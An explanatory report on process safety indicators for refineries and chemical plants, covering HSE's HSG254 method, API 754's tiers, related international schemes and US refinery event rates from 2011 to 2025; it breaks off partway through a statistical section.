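Counting extensions together with overdue actions is sensible, since a site could otherwise clear its backlog by extending its deadlines. The three most popular indicators in the table all measure whether people finished tasks on time. Only seven companies tracked how long a plant ran with failed safety equipment, although this would have been very useful at Texas City. Data on due dates is probably easier to collect. Several companies told CCPS that their computer systems, built to track injuries, did not readily produce the process safety data they wanted.

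### HSG254 in six steps

HSE wrote HSG254 with the Chemical Industries Association, a trade body, after the incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in 2000. Companies do not have to follow it, but three HSE specialists reported in *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators to Ensure the Effective Management* (Travers, Beckett and Carter, 2008) that HSE expected the operators of Britain's highest-hazard sites to have such indicators or to be working on them. The Baker Panel pointed BP to HSG254 as a model, and HSE still offers the 2006 guide on its website.

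The method uses an idea from the psychologist James Reason, who pictured barriers as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. HSE wants managers to find the holes in each slice before they line up, although it notes that one serious hole can be enough to cause an accident.

HSE calls each slice a risk control system, meaning a set of arrangements, such as inspection or staff competence, that controls one source of major accident risk. It calls its method dual assurance because each system has a lagging indicator to show whether it achieved its purpose and a leading indicator to show whether people are doing the work it depends on. HSE allows up to two leading indicators for each system.

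HSE illustrates the method with a chemical storage site that has two tank farms of 80 tanks each. The tanks hold liquids such as petrol, acetone and concentrated sulphuric acid. Ships deliver most of the liquids to a jetty, pipelines carry them to the tanks, and customers' drivers load them into road tankers. One hazard, an overfilled tank, can be followed through all six steps.

**Step 1 is organisation.** The company appoints someone to lead the project, with a team if the site is large. HSE wants employees on the team because they know how systems deteriorate in practice. Senior managers take part because they will have to act on the results.

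In step 2, which sets the scope, the company decides whether the indicators will cover a single plant, a site or the whole business, and then lists what could go wrong. For the storage site, HSE's list includes liquid escaping from tanks, leaks from the dock pipelines and fires during tanker loading. The team then looks for the immediate causes, such as corrosion, impact damage, a valve left open or overfilling. HSE traces overfilling to poor communication, failed instruments, faulty tank gauging or sending the liquid to the wrong tank.

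**Step 3: outcome and lagging indicator.** The team identifies the risk control systems that guard against each cause, then describes the desired outcome of each system. HSE lists four systems for overfilling: staff competence, operating procedures, communication, and instruments and alarms. The desired outcome for instruments and alarms is that they correctly show when the process exceeds its safe limits. The lagging indicator is the number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, in use or during testing. HSE considered counting only the overfills caused by a failed gauge or alarm, but chose the wider indicator because it includes those failures. The wider count should also produce more data, since a site can go for years without an overfill while a few of its many alarms fail their tests.

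**Step 4: critical activities, leading indicators and tolerances.** HSE recommends measuring activities that staff must get right every time, that they do most often, or that tend to deteriorate. Alarms depend on testing and repair, so the leading indicators are the share of tests and the share of repairs that staff complete on schedule.

Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which a shortfall must be reported to senior managers. HSE wants the management team to set it, rather than the person responsible for the work. The tolerance can be zero, so that every late test is reported, or managers can accept some slippage. HSE's final list for the site gives no figures, but suppose that managers want at least 95 per cent of alarm tests done on time. If 60 tests fall due in a month, at least 57 must be done on time. Managers can still overlook a problem when this target is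 met, for example if the three missed tests are for the same tank every month.

HSE calls for an investigation each time a lagging indicator records a failure, and for action each time a leading indicator goes outside its tolerance.

**Step 5: data and reporting.** HSE has found that companies usually collect most of the information already, often for quality control. It recommends putting the results on a single sheet, with the leading and lagging indicators for each system side by side. For companies with several sites, it suggests a traffic-light scheme in which the company-wide light for a system turns red if any site's light is red. This would have helped with one of the problems at BP, where combined figures hid poor results at individual refineries.

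In step 6, the company reviews the indicators every few years to check whether they still match its main risks, which can change when, for instance, it introduces a new process or cuts staff. It also checks whether the tolerances are too strict or too lenient.

HSE develops indicators for nine risk control systems at the storage site. The table shows five of the others. A permit to work is a written authorisation for risky maintenance such as welding.

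| Risk control system | Lagging indicator | Leading indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and maintenance | Unexpected losses of containment from failed equipment | Share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when tested; share of repairs completed on time |
| Staff competence | Transfers that go wrong because staff lack knowledge or experience | Share of transfer staff with the required competence |
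| Control of changes | Times equipment falls below standard because of a poorly managed change | Share of changes with an adequate risk assessment beforehand; share with authorisation beforehand |
| Permit to work | Incidents in which poorly controlled maintenance could have damaged equipment | Share of permits that adequately describe hazards and controls; share of work that follows the permit |
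| Emergency arrangements | Parts of the emergency procedure that fail to work as designed | Share of shutdown systems that work when tested; share of staff who take the right action |

The full list has 9 lagging and 15 leading indicators. That is a lot for a method meant to rely on a few well-chosen measures, and HSE warns that busy managers lose interest when they have too many indicators.

### Reading the two indicators together

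Each risk control system can have good or poor results on its leading and lagging indicators, which gives four combinations. HSE explains only the two mixed ones in detail, and the other two rows follow from the method.

| Leading indicators | Lagging indicator | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Staff are doing the work and the control is achieving its purpose |
| Poor | Good | The leading indicators are too far removed from the control that matters |
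| Good | Poor | Staff are doing the planned work, but the control is ineffective |
| Poor | Poor | Staff are not doing the work and the control is failing |

HSE gives the share of staff who have completed induction training as an example of a leading indicator that is too indirect. Competence in a particular process probably matters more, so a site with a poor induction record could still carry out that process safely.

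HSE's reading of poor leading results alongside a good lagging result is risky, though, because the site might not have had a failure yet. Suppose a type of equipment fails twice a year on average, and neglected maintenance raises that to four times. If failures are independent, the site still has a 37 per cent chance of getting through any one quarter without a failure. A manager who then concluded that the leading indicators were badly chosen would be ignoring an early warning about maintenance.

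For alarms, the problem is worse because the lagging indicator includes failures that staff find during testing. If they do half the tests, they will find roughly half as many faulty alarms, so a worse leading indicator will improve the lagging one. Dividing the number of failures by the number of tests would largely fix this.

Two good results can also mislead if both depend on the same records. The falsely initialled alarm checks at Texas City would have counted as completed tests with no failures. The share of repairs completed on time could have revealed the problem only if staff had entered the reported faults in the system with a due date.

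### Hopkins on leading and lagging

HSE's classification of alarm tests also seems inconsistent with its own definitions. HSE says that weaknesses are found through routine checks with leading indicators and through incidents with lagging ones. An alarm test is a routine check, but HSE counts failed alarm tests in a lagging indicator. For emergency arrangements, by contrast, it treats the results of shutdown tests as leading.

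Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, examined such inconsistencies in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009). He sorted HSE's indicators into three types and showed that their labels depend on which part of HSG254 one follows.

| Type of indicator | Alarm example | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | Inputs versus outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
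| Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Failures found by that activity | Share of alarms that fail when tested | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Failures in use | Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

The second row shows a real inconsistency, but the gap in the first row is debatable, because HSE also describes leading indicators as checks on whether people carry out key activities as intended.

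Hopkins found a different confusion in the Baker Panel's report. The panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, but the problem with BP's injury rate was that it measured personal safety, not process safety. A leading indicator of personal safety, such as the number of ladder-use audits, would have been no better. The panel's own main proposal was a lagging indicator that combined fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries.

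Hopkins argued that it matters more whether events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate, which depends on the size of the group. A regulator can track deaths across a whole industry, but a single site may go many years without one and has to count something more frequent. It may have enough leaks to calculate a useful rate, even though leaks are usually called lagging indicators.

From this he drew an order of priority. The best indicator is the rate at which controls fail in use, because each failure brings the plant closer to an accident. If those failures are too rare to count, a company should count earlier events, going back only as far as it must to find enough of them. Hopkins gave the example of Chinese coal mines, where by his figure well over 10,000 miners died each year. If the mines did more safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody would conclude that safety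 had improved.

Hopkins still thought companies should investigate events that are too unusual to make good indicators. Before the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, for example, part of the plant had become unusually cold, which should have been a warning. The August 2004 release at Texas City was another such event.

Others in the field largely agreed with Hopkins's practical conclusion. Travers and colleagues at HSE had already advised companies not to spend much time deciding whether an indicator was leading or lagging. They recommended setting lagging indicators at the earliest deviation a site can reasonably detect, such as a high level or low flow, before any material escapes. API quoted Hopkins in its 2012 testimony and described its four tiers as a continuum from most lagging to most leading.

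The IChemE Safety Centre, an industry-funded body linked to Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, kept the word "leading" but used it for two kinds of metric. Its *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015) covers the percentage of work done properly, which should approach 100, and counts of weaknesses in single barriers, which should fall. The Centre conceded that the second kind is a lagging indicator for the barrier it measures.

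Both kinds of measure are still worth keeping, whatever they are called, because, as Travers and colleagues pointed out, a lagging indicator does not show why a control failed. If more alarms fail in use, a manager needs to know whether staff skipped the tests, delayed the repairs, or did both on time but had unsuitable equipment. Hopkins's order of priority is better for judging whether safety has improved, while HSE's pairs are more useful for finding out what to fix.

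### Counting activity instead of quality

Many Tier 4 indicators count work without measuring how well people did it. Hopkins considered this especially dangerous when a company ties bonuses to the results. A manager who has to close more audit actions can do so by putting more staff on the job or by accepting weaker solutions. A manager who needs more trained staff can shorten the course. Neither manager has to lie, but understating the number of equipment failures takes some dishonesty, so Hopkins thought failure rates were safer to use.

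He may have been too optimistic about failure rates. Fear kept some staff at Texas City from reporting events, and a manager can benefit from that silence without falsifying anything. Failures that instruments record automatically are less prone to this problem than failures that people have to report.

Companies can improve activity measures by checking results. Travers and colleagues used training as an example. A site might first measure the share of staff who have attended a course, then question them to find the share who understand the task, and finally watch them work to find the share who do it safely. Each successive measure is closer to what the site wants to know, but takes more time and skilled judgement.

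Even a measure of competence can miss the most important gap. IChemE Safety Centre defines one as follows:

conformance = process safety roles assessed as competent ÷ total process safety roles × 100

If 49 of 50 roles pass, the site scores 98 per cent, even if the role that fails belongs to the only supervisor on shift during a startup. A figure based on the full staff list would not have shown the gap in supervision at Texas City. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends collecting the data weekly, in line with the staff roster, and using assessors from outside the site's management.

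Another weakness is that sites choose their own indicators, so they can pick measures on which they already do well. In the CCPS survey, 12 of the 33 companies that answered the question said they replaced measures once the results improved. They had good reasons, such as moving attention to weaker areas, and many kept collecting the old data. But an outsider who saw only the current indicators could not tell whether a company had solved a problem or stopped monitoring it.

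Some measures are worth dropping. Companies told CCPS that they had stopped tracking the number of audit findings, the number of contractor audits and the number of changes processed, because these measures did not lead to better performance. It is hard to tell whether an increase in any of them is good or bad. For example, more audit findings could mean that the plant is worse or that the auditor is better.

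The IChemE Safety Centre advises managers to look more closely when every leading indicator is good and improving, and to welcome a poor result as a chance to fix something before an accident. Hopkins wanted companies to investigate a poor result before penalising anyone, since the people responsible may not have had enough staff or money to do the work.

### Should Tiers 3 and 4 be standardised?

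The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, or CSB, evaluated API 754 in 2012 and objected that the Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators were neither standardised nor adjusted for site size. It also found the rules for reporting them much weaker and vaguer than those for Tiers 1 and 2, but thought most individual sites would have too few Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to give a useful measure of performance. Together these objections are serious, because they mean the public can compare sites only on rare events. Data on the more frequent events are not comparable and mostly stay inside the company. According to ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators*, a trade press report, the Board concluded that regulators and the public would not be able to evaluate individual sites effectively.

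API defended the flexibility in its testimony that July. Companies can compare an indicator only if they all define it the same way, and API thought this was possible for Tiers 1 and 2 but not for Tiers 3 and 4, because plants differ too much. Some only blend liquids, while others run reactions that release a great deal of heat at extreme pressures, so they need different barriers. In 2022, CCPS still described Tiers 3 and 4 as too specific to each facility for benchmarking.

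API's argument is strongest for Tier 3 counts. A plant with 500 relief valves will probably record more valve openings than one with 50, and a plant that adds automatic shutdowns may record more demands on its safety systems while becoming safer. Publishing such counts could discourage a site from installing this equipment or setting its alarms to go off early.

The argument is weaker for many Tier 4 indicators. Very different sites can calculate the percentage of safety-critical inspections that are overdue, and a percentage already allows for the size of the site. But each site decides which equipment is safety-critical and how often to inspect it. A site could improve its score by listing less equipment as safety-critical or inspecting it less often, so a common standard would have to cover those decisions too.

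The IChemE Safety Centre went some way towards this by defining 21 leading metrics for use across industries, partly so that companies could compare results. It gave each metric a calculation method and a suggested direction for improvement. But it left companies to decide which roles count as process safety roles and did not try to define categories of safety-critical equipment, so two companies could use the same formula and measure different things.

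HSE tried standardising indicators by hazard instead. As Travers and colleagues describe, it worked with a group of British chlorine users to identify the main hazards on their sites, the controls they relied on and a long list of possible indicators. Each site then chose a smaller set. Plants that handle the same chemical share many controls, so common definitions are more realistic for them than for the whole industry. But if each site chooses its own indicators, two plants may still have few in common.

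API 754 requires each site to report its figures for all four tiers to its employees and their representatives every year. The site must also give the local community a summary for Tiers 1 and 2, but it can decide whether to include Tiers 3 and 4.

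## Who adopted the indicators, and who must publish them

API 754 is voluntary, so its reporting rules bind only the companies that adopt it. Its tiers have still spread well beyond American refineries. Three industry bodies built schemes on them: the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), whose members drill wells and run oil and gas fields; the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA); and Concawe, the research association of Europe's oil refiners. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, wrote more general guidance. Norway's offshore regulator runs a quite different programme called RNNP.

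| Scheme | What it counts | Threshold | Denominator | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API 754 | Tier 1 and Tier 2 events at refineries and chemical plants | API's criteria | 200,000 hours worked | The public, as industry totals; staff and neighbours, for their own site |
| IOGP Report 456 | Tier 1 and Tier 2 events at wells and production sites | API's criteria, adapted to wells | 1,000,000 hours worked | The public, without company names |
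| ICCA metric | Chemical plant events that meet at least the Tier 2 criteria | API's quantities or ICCA's own | 200,000 hours worked | National associations and ICCA |
| Concawe reports | Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in refining, distribution and retail | API's criteria | 1,000,000 hours worked | The public, as industry totals |
| OECD guidance | Whatever each user chooses | None | None | Each user decides |
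| RNNP | Precursors of major accidents offshore | Differs by precursor | Hours worked | The public, as national trends |

The choice of denominator means that a rate of 0.5 in a Concawe report equals a rate of 0.1 in API's terms.

### Three schemes built on API's tiers

IOGP first published Report 456 in 2011. The current third edition dates from May 2023, and IOGP's *Enhancing Process Safety in Upstream Operations* applies it to events from 2023 onwards. The third edition follows the 2021 edition of API 754, so it predates the dollar thresholds that API adjusted in August 2026. IOGP left some of API's rules optional. *The new IOGP 456 3rd Ed* (Malaspina, 2024) says that severity weights, which API made compulsory in 2021, are not mandatory under Report 456.

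The hardest part of adapting API's tiers to drilling is deciding when a well has had a release. During drilling, oil, gas or water can push into the well from the surrounding rock. Drillers call this a kick, and it can become a blowout if the crew loses control of it. Report 456 excludes a kick from Tiers 1 and 2 unless material escapes above ground, above the seabed or onto the rig floor. Similarly, the overfilling of the tower at Texas City would not have counted in those tiers until material escaped. IOGP classifies well control incidents separately, which partly makes up for this exclusion.

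Companies decide whether to send IOGP their figures. IOGP (2026) warns that the results do not necessarily represent the whole industry. The missing events can be serious. IOGP (2025) mentions three fatal Tier 1 events in 2024 that it left out of the main counts because the companies involved had not taken part in that data collection. IOGP knew about these events only because the companies had reported the deaths in its separate survey of injuries.

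The chemical industry's metric dates from 2012, when ICCA's board responded to several well-publicised accidents by asking for one measure that companies everywhere could use. A task force adopted API's Tier 2 criteria as the minimum for counting an event. It let companies choose between API's threshold quantities and a set based on chemical safety labels. According to ICCA (2025), the task force expected the choice to make little difference to the overall count, but it cautioned companies against comparing themselves with companies that used the other set.

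ICCA's rules also differ from API's in smaller ways. Unlike API, ICCA includes fines and emergency response in the direct cost of a fire. A fire that does $2,000 of damage and leads to a $1,000 fine therefore passes the $2,500 threshold under ICCA's rules but not API's. Both use severity scores of 1, 3, 9 and 27, but a fire with $30 million of direct cost scores 27 for damage on ICCA's table and 9 on API's. ICCA intends its table only for companies that use the label-based thresholds, and it warns against comparing scores from the two tables.

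ICCA asks only for the number of events and the hours worked, and it accepts a single total from anyone who cannot separate Tier 1 from Tier 2. In such a total, an explosion that kills ten people counts the same as a fire that does $2,500 of damage. The data are also more than a year old when ICCA receives them, since the reporting cycle that ran from February to April 2025 collected figures for 2023.

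Concawe has collected injury figures since 1993 and process safety events since 2009. *European downstream oil industry safety performance* (Burton and den Haan, 2013) reports that 18 companies supplied events for the first year and 33 for 2012. Over those years the event rate fell from 4.1 to 1.7 per million hours, though some of the fall may have come from lower rates at the companies that joined. Coverage is now close to complete, with 41 of 42 companies with refining operations submitting their events for 2024 (Banner and Davidson, 2025, *European downstream oil industry safety performance*).

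Those companies and the distribution and retail businesses recorded 65 Tier 1 and 139 Tier 2 events in 2024. The combined rate was 0.38 per million hours worked, but the rate was 0.64 in refining and only 0.08 in distribution and retail, where delivery drivers and petrol station staff work many hours and have few events. A company with a large chain of petrol stations could therefore report a lower overall rate than one that only refines oil, even if its refineries had a higher rate.

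The same figures show why injury counts are a poor substitute for process safety indicators. In 2024, Tier 1 events caused 18 of the 572 injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, or 3 per cent, but five of the eight deaths. All five died in one explosion during tanker loading.

Concawe publishes only totals because, it reasonably argues, companies interpret the definitions differently and direct comparisons could mislead. But Burton and den Haan also noted that most participating companies were willing to share their data openly with one another, so the companies seem more worried about comparisons by outsiders than about comparison in general.

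The OECD wrote its guidance for public authorities and communities as well as companies, so a fire service or a town near a chemical plant can use it to check its own preparations for an accident. Users choose outcome indicators, which show whether safety has improved, and activities indicators, which show whether people are doing the work that should improve it. This pairing resembles HSE's. The guidance does not produce a common count, and it is no better suited than HSE's to comparing sites.

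### Norway's weighted precursors

Under Report 456, a kick that the crew contains does not count toward the rate. Norway's offshore regulator, now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, does count such well control incidents. Its RNNP programme, which began around 2000, tracks the precursors of offshore accidents that could kill many people. These include oil and gas leaks, well control incidents, ships on a collision course with a platform, and damage to a platform's structure or moorings. Most of these can count even if nothing is released.

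A simple total of such different events would mean very little, so RNNP gives each type a weight. The weight is the number of deaths to expect, on average, from one event of that type:

weight = chance that the event becomes a major accident × deaths expected if it does

total indicator = sum over all types of (number of events × weight) ÷ hours worked

Suppose a gas leak of a certain size has a 1 in 500 chance of causing an accident that would kill 10 people, which gives it a weight of 0.02. Suppose a ship on a collision course has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an accident that would kill 50, which gives it a weight of 0.01. The next table uses these invented weights and assumes that hours worked stay the same.

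| | Gas leaks | Ships on collision course | Events in total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Second year | 18 | 6 | 24 | 0.42 |

The number of events falls by a fifth, but the weighted total rises by 5 per cent because leaks, which carry twice the weight, have replaced ships. A manager who looked only at the number of events would miss this increase.

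The real weights are higher for large leaks than for small ones. They also depend on the type of installation, because a leak on a crowded platform endangers more people than one on a platform that is normally empty. Specialists derive the weights from risk analyses, accident records and their own judgement.

API's severity weights mostly score what actually happened, whereas RNNP scores every event by the harm it could have done. Under RNNP, a gas leak that disperses harmlessly still counts for the deaths it might have caused, so the total depends less on luck. RNNP also measures every precursor in expected deaths, while API's categories have no common scale.

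The total indicator's weakness is that it depends on the weights, and major accidents are too rare to check them directly. If better gas detectors halved the chance that a leak would explode, the total would not change until somebody revised the weight for leaks. A few heavily weighted events can also make the total jump from one year to the next, so the regulator averages over three years. It treats the total as a guide to the trend, not a measurement of the actual risk.

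RNNP also collects the results of tests on safety equipment, such as gas detectors and shutdown valves, and divides the number of failures by the number of tests. This avoids the flaw in HSE's alarm indicator, which improves when staff do fewer tests. Norwegian law requires operators to report serious incidents to the regulator, so RNNP does not depend on voluntary reporting.

### The dispute over who wrote API 754

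In the United States, the Chemical Safety Board asked API, a trade association, and the United Steelworkers to write the standard together, and both agreed. API set up a committee under the procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that oversees voluntary standards, and the union joined it. The union withdrew on 4 August 2009 in protest at the committee's imbalance between management and other members, according to *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012). API continued with the remaining members and published the standard in April 2010.

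The balance of votes mattered because the committee was deciding what companies would have to disclose, and their representatives held a large majority. People who live near a refinery or work in one may want figures that its owner would prefer to keep private, and they had very little say after the union left. Companies do know the most about their own plants, though, and few might have adopted a standard they had no part in writing.

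In June 2012, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed nine serious shortcomings in the standard, several of them concerning the committee. The Board found the committee far too heavily weighted towards industry even before the union left. It noted that the committee had no regulators, community groups, environmental organisations, statisticians or epidemiologists, and very little input from the nuclear, transport and health industries, which had used indicators for longer. The Board's first objection was that most sites would have too few Tier 1 and Tier 2 events to measure, a problem a statistician might well have raised.

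API could still call the standard ANSI-approved, since ANSI checks whether a committee followed its procedures and does not judge the technical content. Manuel Gomez, the Board's director of recommendations, told a public hearing that July (CSB, 2012) that the Board had wanted more than ANSI's minimum, including a wider mix of people and scientific disciplines. He also said the Board hoped public reporting would push companies to improve, as the Toxics Release Inventory had been meant to do. The inventory is a federal register, created under a 1986 law, in which companies publicly report their releases of toxic substances.

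The first edition of API 754 fell well short of that hope. It allowed companies to delay public reporting for the first few years while they checked the quality of their data. Gomez told the hearing that the Board did not know when reporting would start or what it would contain. The standard required "summaries" without making clear what they had to include.

Despite these objections, the Board voted two to one to rate API's response as acceptable but unfinished, because API had promised an early revision. Mark Griffon, who voted against, thought API had not adequately dealt with some parts of the recommendation.

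The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed the matter in October 2022, after reviewing the third edition, and classed API's work as an "acceptable alternative action". It accepted that the committee had met ANSI's requirements for openness and balance, but said API had not met the condition about diverse membership. Membership was voluntary, and although API had invited a broad range of participants, the committee still had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups.

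The decision is reasonable as a finding that a usable national standard now exists, but less convincing on disclosure. The Board noted that the standard identified indicators for nationwide public reporting. However, in explaining the closure, it did not address its earlier objection that the public would learn too little about individual sites.

### What the law requires

ANSI standards have no legal force unless a government adopts them in its regulations. API 754's requirement that a company "shall" report its Tier 1 events applies only to companies that claim to follow the standard. The Board added in 2012 that calling API 754 a "recommended practice" left its standing unclear. Federal process safety rules require companies to follow generally accepted good engineering practice, and a company could doubt whether a recommended practice qualified.

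American federal law requires companies to report individual accidents but does not require them to publish process safety rates. A 2020 rule requires companies to notify the Chemical Safety Board within eight hours of a release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage. The Environmental Protection Agency requires plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to file a risk management plan, which includes a five-year history of serious accidents. Neither requirement covers overdue inspections, demands on safety systems or most of the other events in Tiers 3 and 4.

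California goes further. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, the state wrote new refinery safety rules, which took effect in October 2017. Each refinery has to send the local enforcement agency a set of process safety indicators every year:

- overdue inspections of pipes and pressure vessels;
- overdue actions from hazard studies and from investigations of major incidents;
- the number of major incidents;
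- temporary repairs still in place after the date set for a permanent one.

Most of these are Tier 4 measures in API's terms. API had resisted standard indicators for that tier, but California wrote common definitions for all its refineries. Its task was easier than API's because it covered only one industry in one state. California also counts a fire, explosion or release as a major incident if it could have killed or seriously harmed someone, even if nobody was hurt.

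Britain has no general duty to publish process safety indicators, although HSE expects the highest-hazard sites to use them. Companies must, however, report certain dangerous occurrences to the authorities under 2013 regulations, whether or not anyone is injured. One example is a sudden, uncontrolled release of 500 kg or more of flammable gas in the open air, which is also API's outdoor Tier 1 threshold. The British threshold for flammable gas inside a building is 10 kg, a fifth of API's indoor Tier 1 threshold. A British refinery may therefore have to report an indoor leak that API's scheme would not count in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

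The European Union's Seveso III Directive covers more than 11,000 industrial sites and sets strict rules on inspections and access to information, according to the European Commission (2025). National governments must report major accidents to the Commission, including any accident with dangerous substances that causes a death. The directive does not require sites to publish a rate of smaller releases, so Concawe's counts remain voluntary.

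### Bonuses and rankings

Companies also use safety figures to decide pay. Griffon told the 2012 hearing that, five years after the reports on Texas City, the Board's investigators were still finding companies that linked bonuses to injury rates.

The best-known case is Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its 2011 statement to shareholders, the company described 2010 as its best year ever for safety and awarded its executives part of their safety bonus. The bonus formula used the rate of recordable injuries and a score for the potential severity of incidents, and both were good across the fleet as a whole. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

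The formula seems to have worked as written, so the problem was its design. Transocean had thousands of employees, so the injuries from a single blowout had little effect on its injury rate. Using Tier 1 events instead of injuries would not have solved this, because the blowout would have counted as one event. Weighting events by severity would have helped more, but API's points for worker deaths stop rising after the second death.

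Adding process safety measures to a bonus can change what people do, and dropping such a measure seems to have slowed safety work at Texas City. But a bonus also makes it more tempting to underestimate releases or not report them.

Public rankings would create the same temptation, and they would also be unreliable. Most refineries have no more than one or two Tier 1 events a year, so a single event could move a site from the top of a ranking to the bottom. The Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, records quantities that plants release every year, so its figures are rarely zero. None of the industry schemes in the table publishes a ranking of named companies.

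As a remedy, the Board proposed that API 754 prohibit reprisals against employees and managers who report near misses or insist on repairs, in language as binding as that in the American standard for occupational health and safety management. This would address the fear that BP's business plan described at Texas City. It would do less about managers who classify events and also earn bonuses for having few of them. To avoid that conflict of interest, a company needs to assign the classification to someone whose pay does not depend on the result.

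## What fifteen years of refinery counts can show

API publishes yearly totals of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events at American refineries, currently covering 2011 to 2025. The rates below are events per 200,000 hours worked. Each five-year average covers the year shown and the four before it.

| Year | Refineries | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 1 five-year average | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
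| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.1232 | | 359 | 0.2681 |
| 2012 | 78 | 106 | 0.0749 | | 315 | 0.2226 |
| 2013 | 80 | 100 | 0.0711 | | 315 | 0.2240 |
| 2014 | 85 | 118 | 0.0782 | | 319 | 0.2114 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.0952 | 0.0882 | 290 | 0.1878 |
| 2016 | 96 | 84 | 0.0548 | 0.0749 | 260 | 0.1695 |
| 2017 | 92 | 101 | 0.0716 | 0.0743 | 253 | 0.1794 |
| 2018 | 100 | 91 | 0.0560 | 0.0710 | 281 | 0.1728 |
| 2019 | 99 | 102 | 0.0608 | 0.0674 | 264 | 0.1574 |
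| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.0612 | 0.0606 | 182 | 0.1311 |
| 2021 | 96 | 96 | 0.0770 | 0.0646 | 219 | 0.1756 |
| 2022 | 95 | 92 | 0.0682 | 0.0639 | 233 | 0.1728 |
| 2023 | 96 | 85 | 0.0604 | 0.0651 | 211 | 0.1500 |
| 2024 | 94 | 90 | 0.0654 | 0.0662 | 234 | 0.1699 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.0574 | 0.0655 | 182 | 0.1356 |

Between 2011 and 2025, Tier 1 events fell from 165 to 77 and the Tier 1 rate fell from 0.1232 to 0.0574, both drops of 53 per cent. The number of refineries reporting rose from 75 to 92, and their share of national refining capacity rose from 80 to 94 per cent. But the counts and rates together imply about 268 million hours worked in both years, so either the refineries that joined were small or the others had cut their hours.

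API's table gives the 2011 Tier 2 rate as 0.2861, which is a misprint. The 0.2681 in its chart is correct, because 359 events over 268 million hours make a rate of 0.268.

Changes in hours worked can also move the rate and the count in opposite directions. Tier 1 events fell from 102 in 2019 to 96 in 2021, but the rate rose 27 per cent because hours worked fell by about a quarter.

### A steep first year

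Much of the fall happened between 2011 and 2012, when the Tier 1 rate dropped by 39 per cent. Refineries are very unlikely to have become that much safer in a year, and companies were still learning how to count events. In *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention*, Keim (2012) told the Chemical Safety Board that companies needed time to train staff, set up reporting systems and settle questions of interpretation. API issued clarifications in February 2012 and posted at least 25 new answers about how to classify events. Keim expected 2012 to be the first year with totals mature enough to publish.

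The combined rate in the European refiners' count also dropped steeply at the start, falling 44 per cent between 2009 and 2010, while the number of companies reporting rose by a third (Concawe, 2013). The same pattern in two separate schemes suggests that part of the first-year drop came from changes in who reported and how they classified events, but neither set of totals is detailed enough to show how much.

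API's headline figure also depends heavily on the first year, 2011. API reports that its rolling averages have fallen since 2012 by 33 per cent for Tier 1 and 34 per cent for Tier 2. But the 2012 average covers only 2011 and 2012, so the unusual first year makes up half of it. The Tier 1 fall is 26 per cent if measured from the first full five-year average, for 2011 to 2015, and 13 per cent if measured from the average for 2012 to 2016, which leaves out 2011.

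### Did the rate halve in a decade?

The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), a trade association for refiners and petrochemical companies, claims in *Health & Safety* (2025) that rates of Tier 1 events "have been cut in half over the last decade".

AFPM's own figures for 2011 to 2022 show the refining rate halving over a decade only if the decade starts in 2011. The rate fell 51 per cent between 2011 and 2021, from 0.1553 to 0.0768, but 31 per cent between 2012 and 2022. The claim of a halving also covers petrochemical plants, whose rate fell from 0.117 in 2011 to 0.0672 in 2022 and never fell to half its 2011 level.

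AFPM's refining rate started higher than API's because more refineries reported to AFPM. For 2011, AFPM had 225 Tier 1 events at 105 refineries, and API had 165 events at 75. AFPM's total therefore included 30 more refineries and 60 more events, but only about 8 per cent more hours worked. If all of API's refineries also reported to AFPM, the other 30 had a combined rate of about 0.55, more than four times that of API's group. The ratio for 2012 is similar. From 2019 the two associations' counts are identical.

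This suggests that API's series understates the improvement. As refineries with high rates joined API's group, they would have raised its average and hidden some of the progress at refineries already in it. AFPM's group covered at least 92 per cent of national capacity from the start, so its data are the better guide to the early years.

The next table shows how much the fall in the Tier 1 rate depends on the starting period and the group of refineries. Each figure is the fall from the starting period to the 2021 to 2025 average of 0.0655.

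| Starting period | API's refineries | AFPM's refineries |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 33% | 48% |
| 2011–15 | 26% | 40% |
| 2012–16 | 13% | 28% |

The 28 per cent fall in the bottom row is probably the fairest single estimate, because it uses the fuller group and leaves out the year when companies were learning the rules. The fall is substantial, though well short of half, and some of it may come from the rule changes of 2016 and 2021.

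### Telling a change from luck

The Tier 1 rate has not clearly improved since about 2020. The five-year average reached its lowest point that year, at 0.0606, and has since stayed between 0.0639 and 0.0662. API says the averages have reached a plateau. Tier 1 events fell from 90 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

To see why, suppose that events happen independently and that the underlying risk stays the same from year to year. The yearly count will still vary. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation, is roughly the square root of the count. For the difference between two years, the equivalent measure is the standard error:

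standard error of the difference = √(first count + second count)

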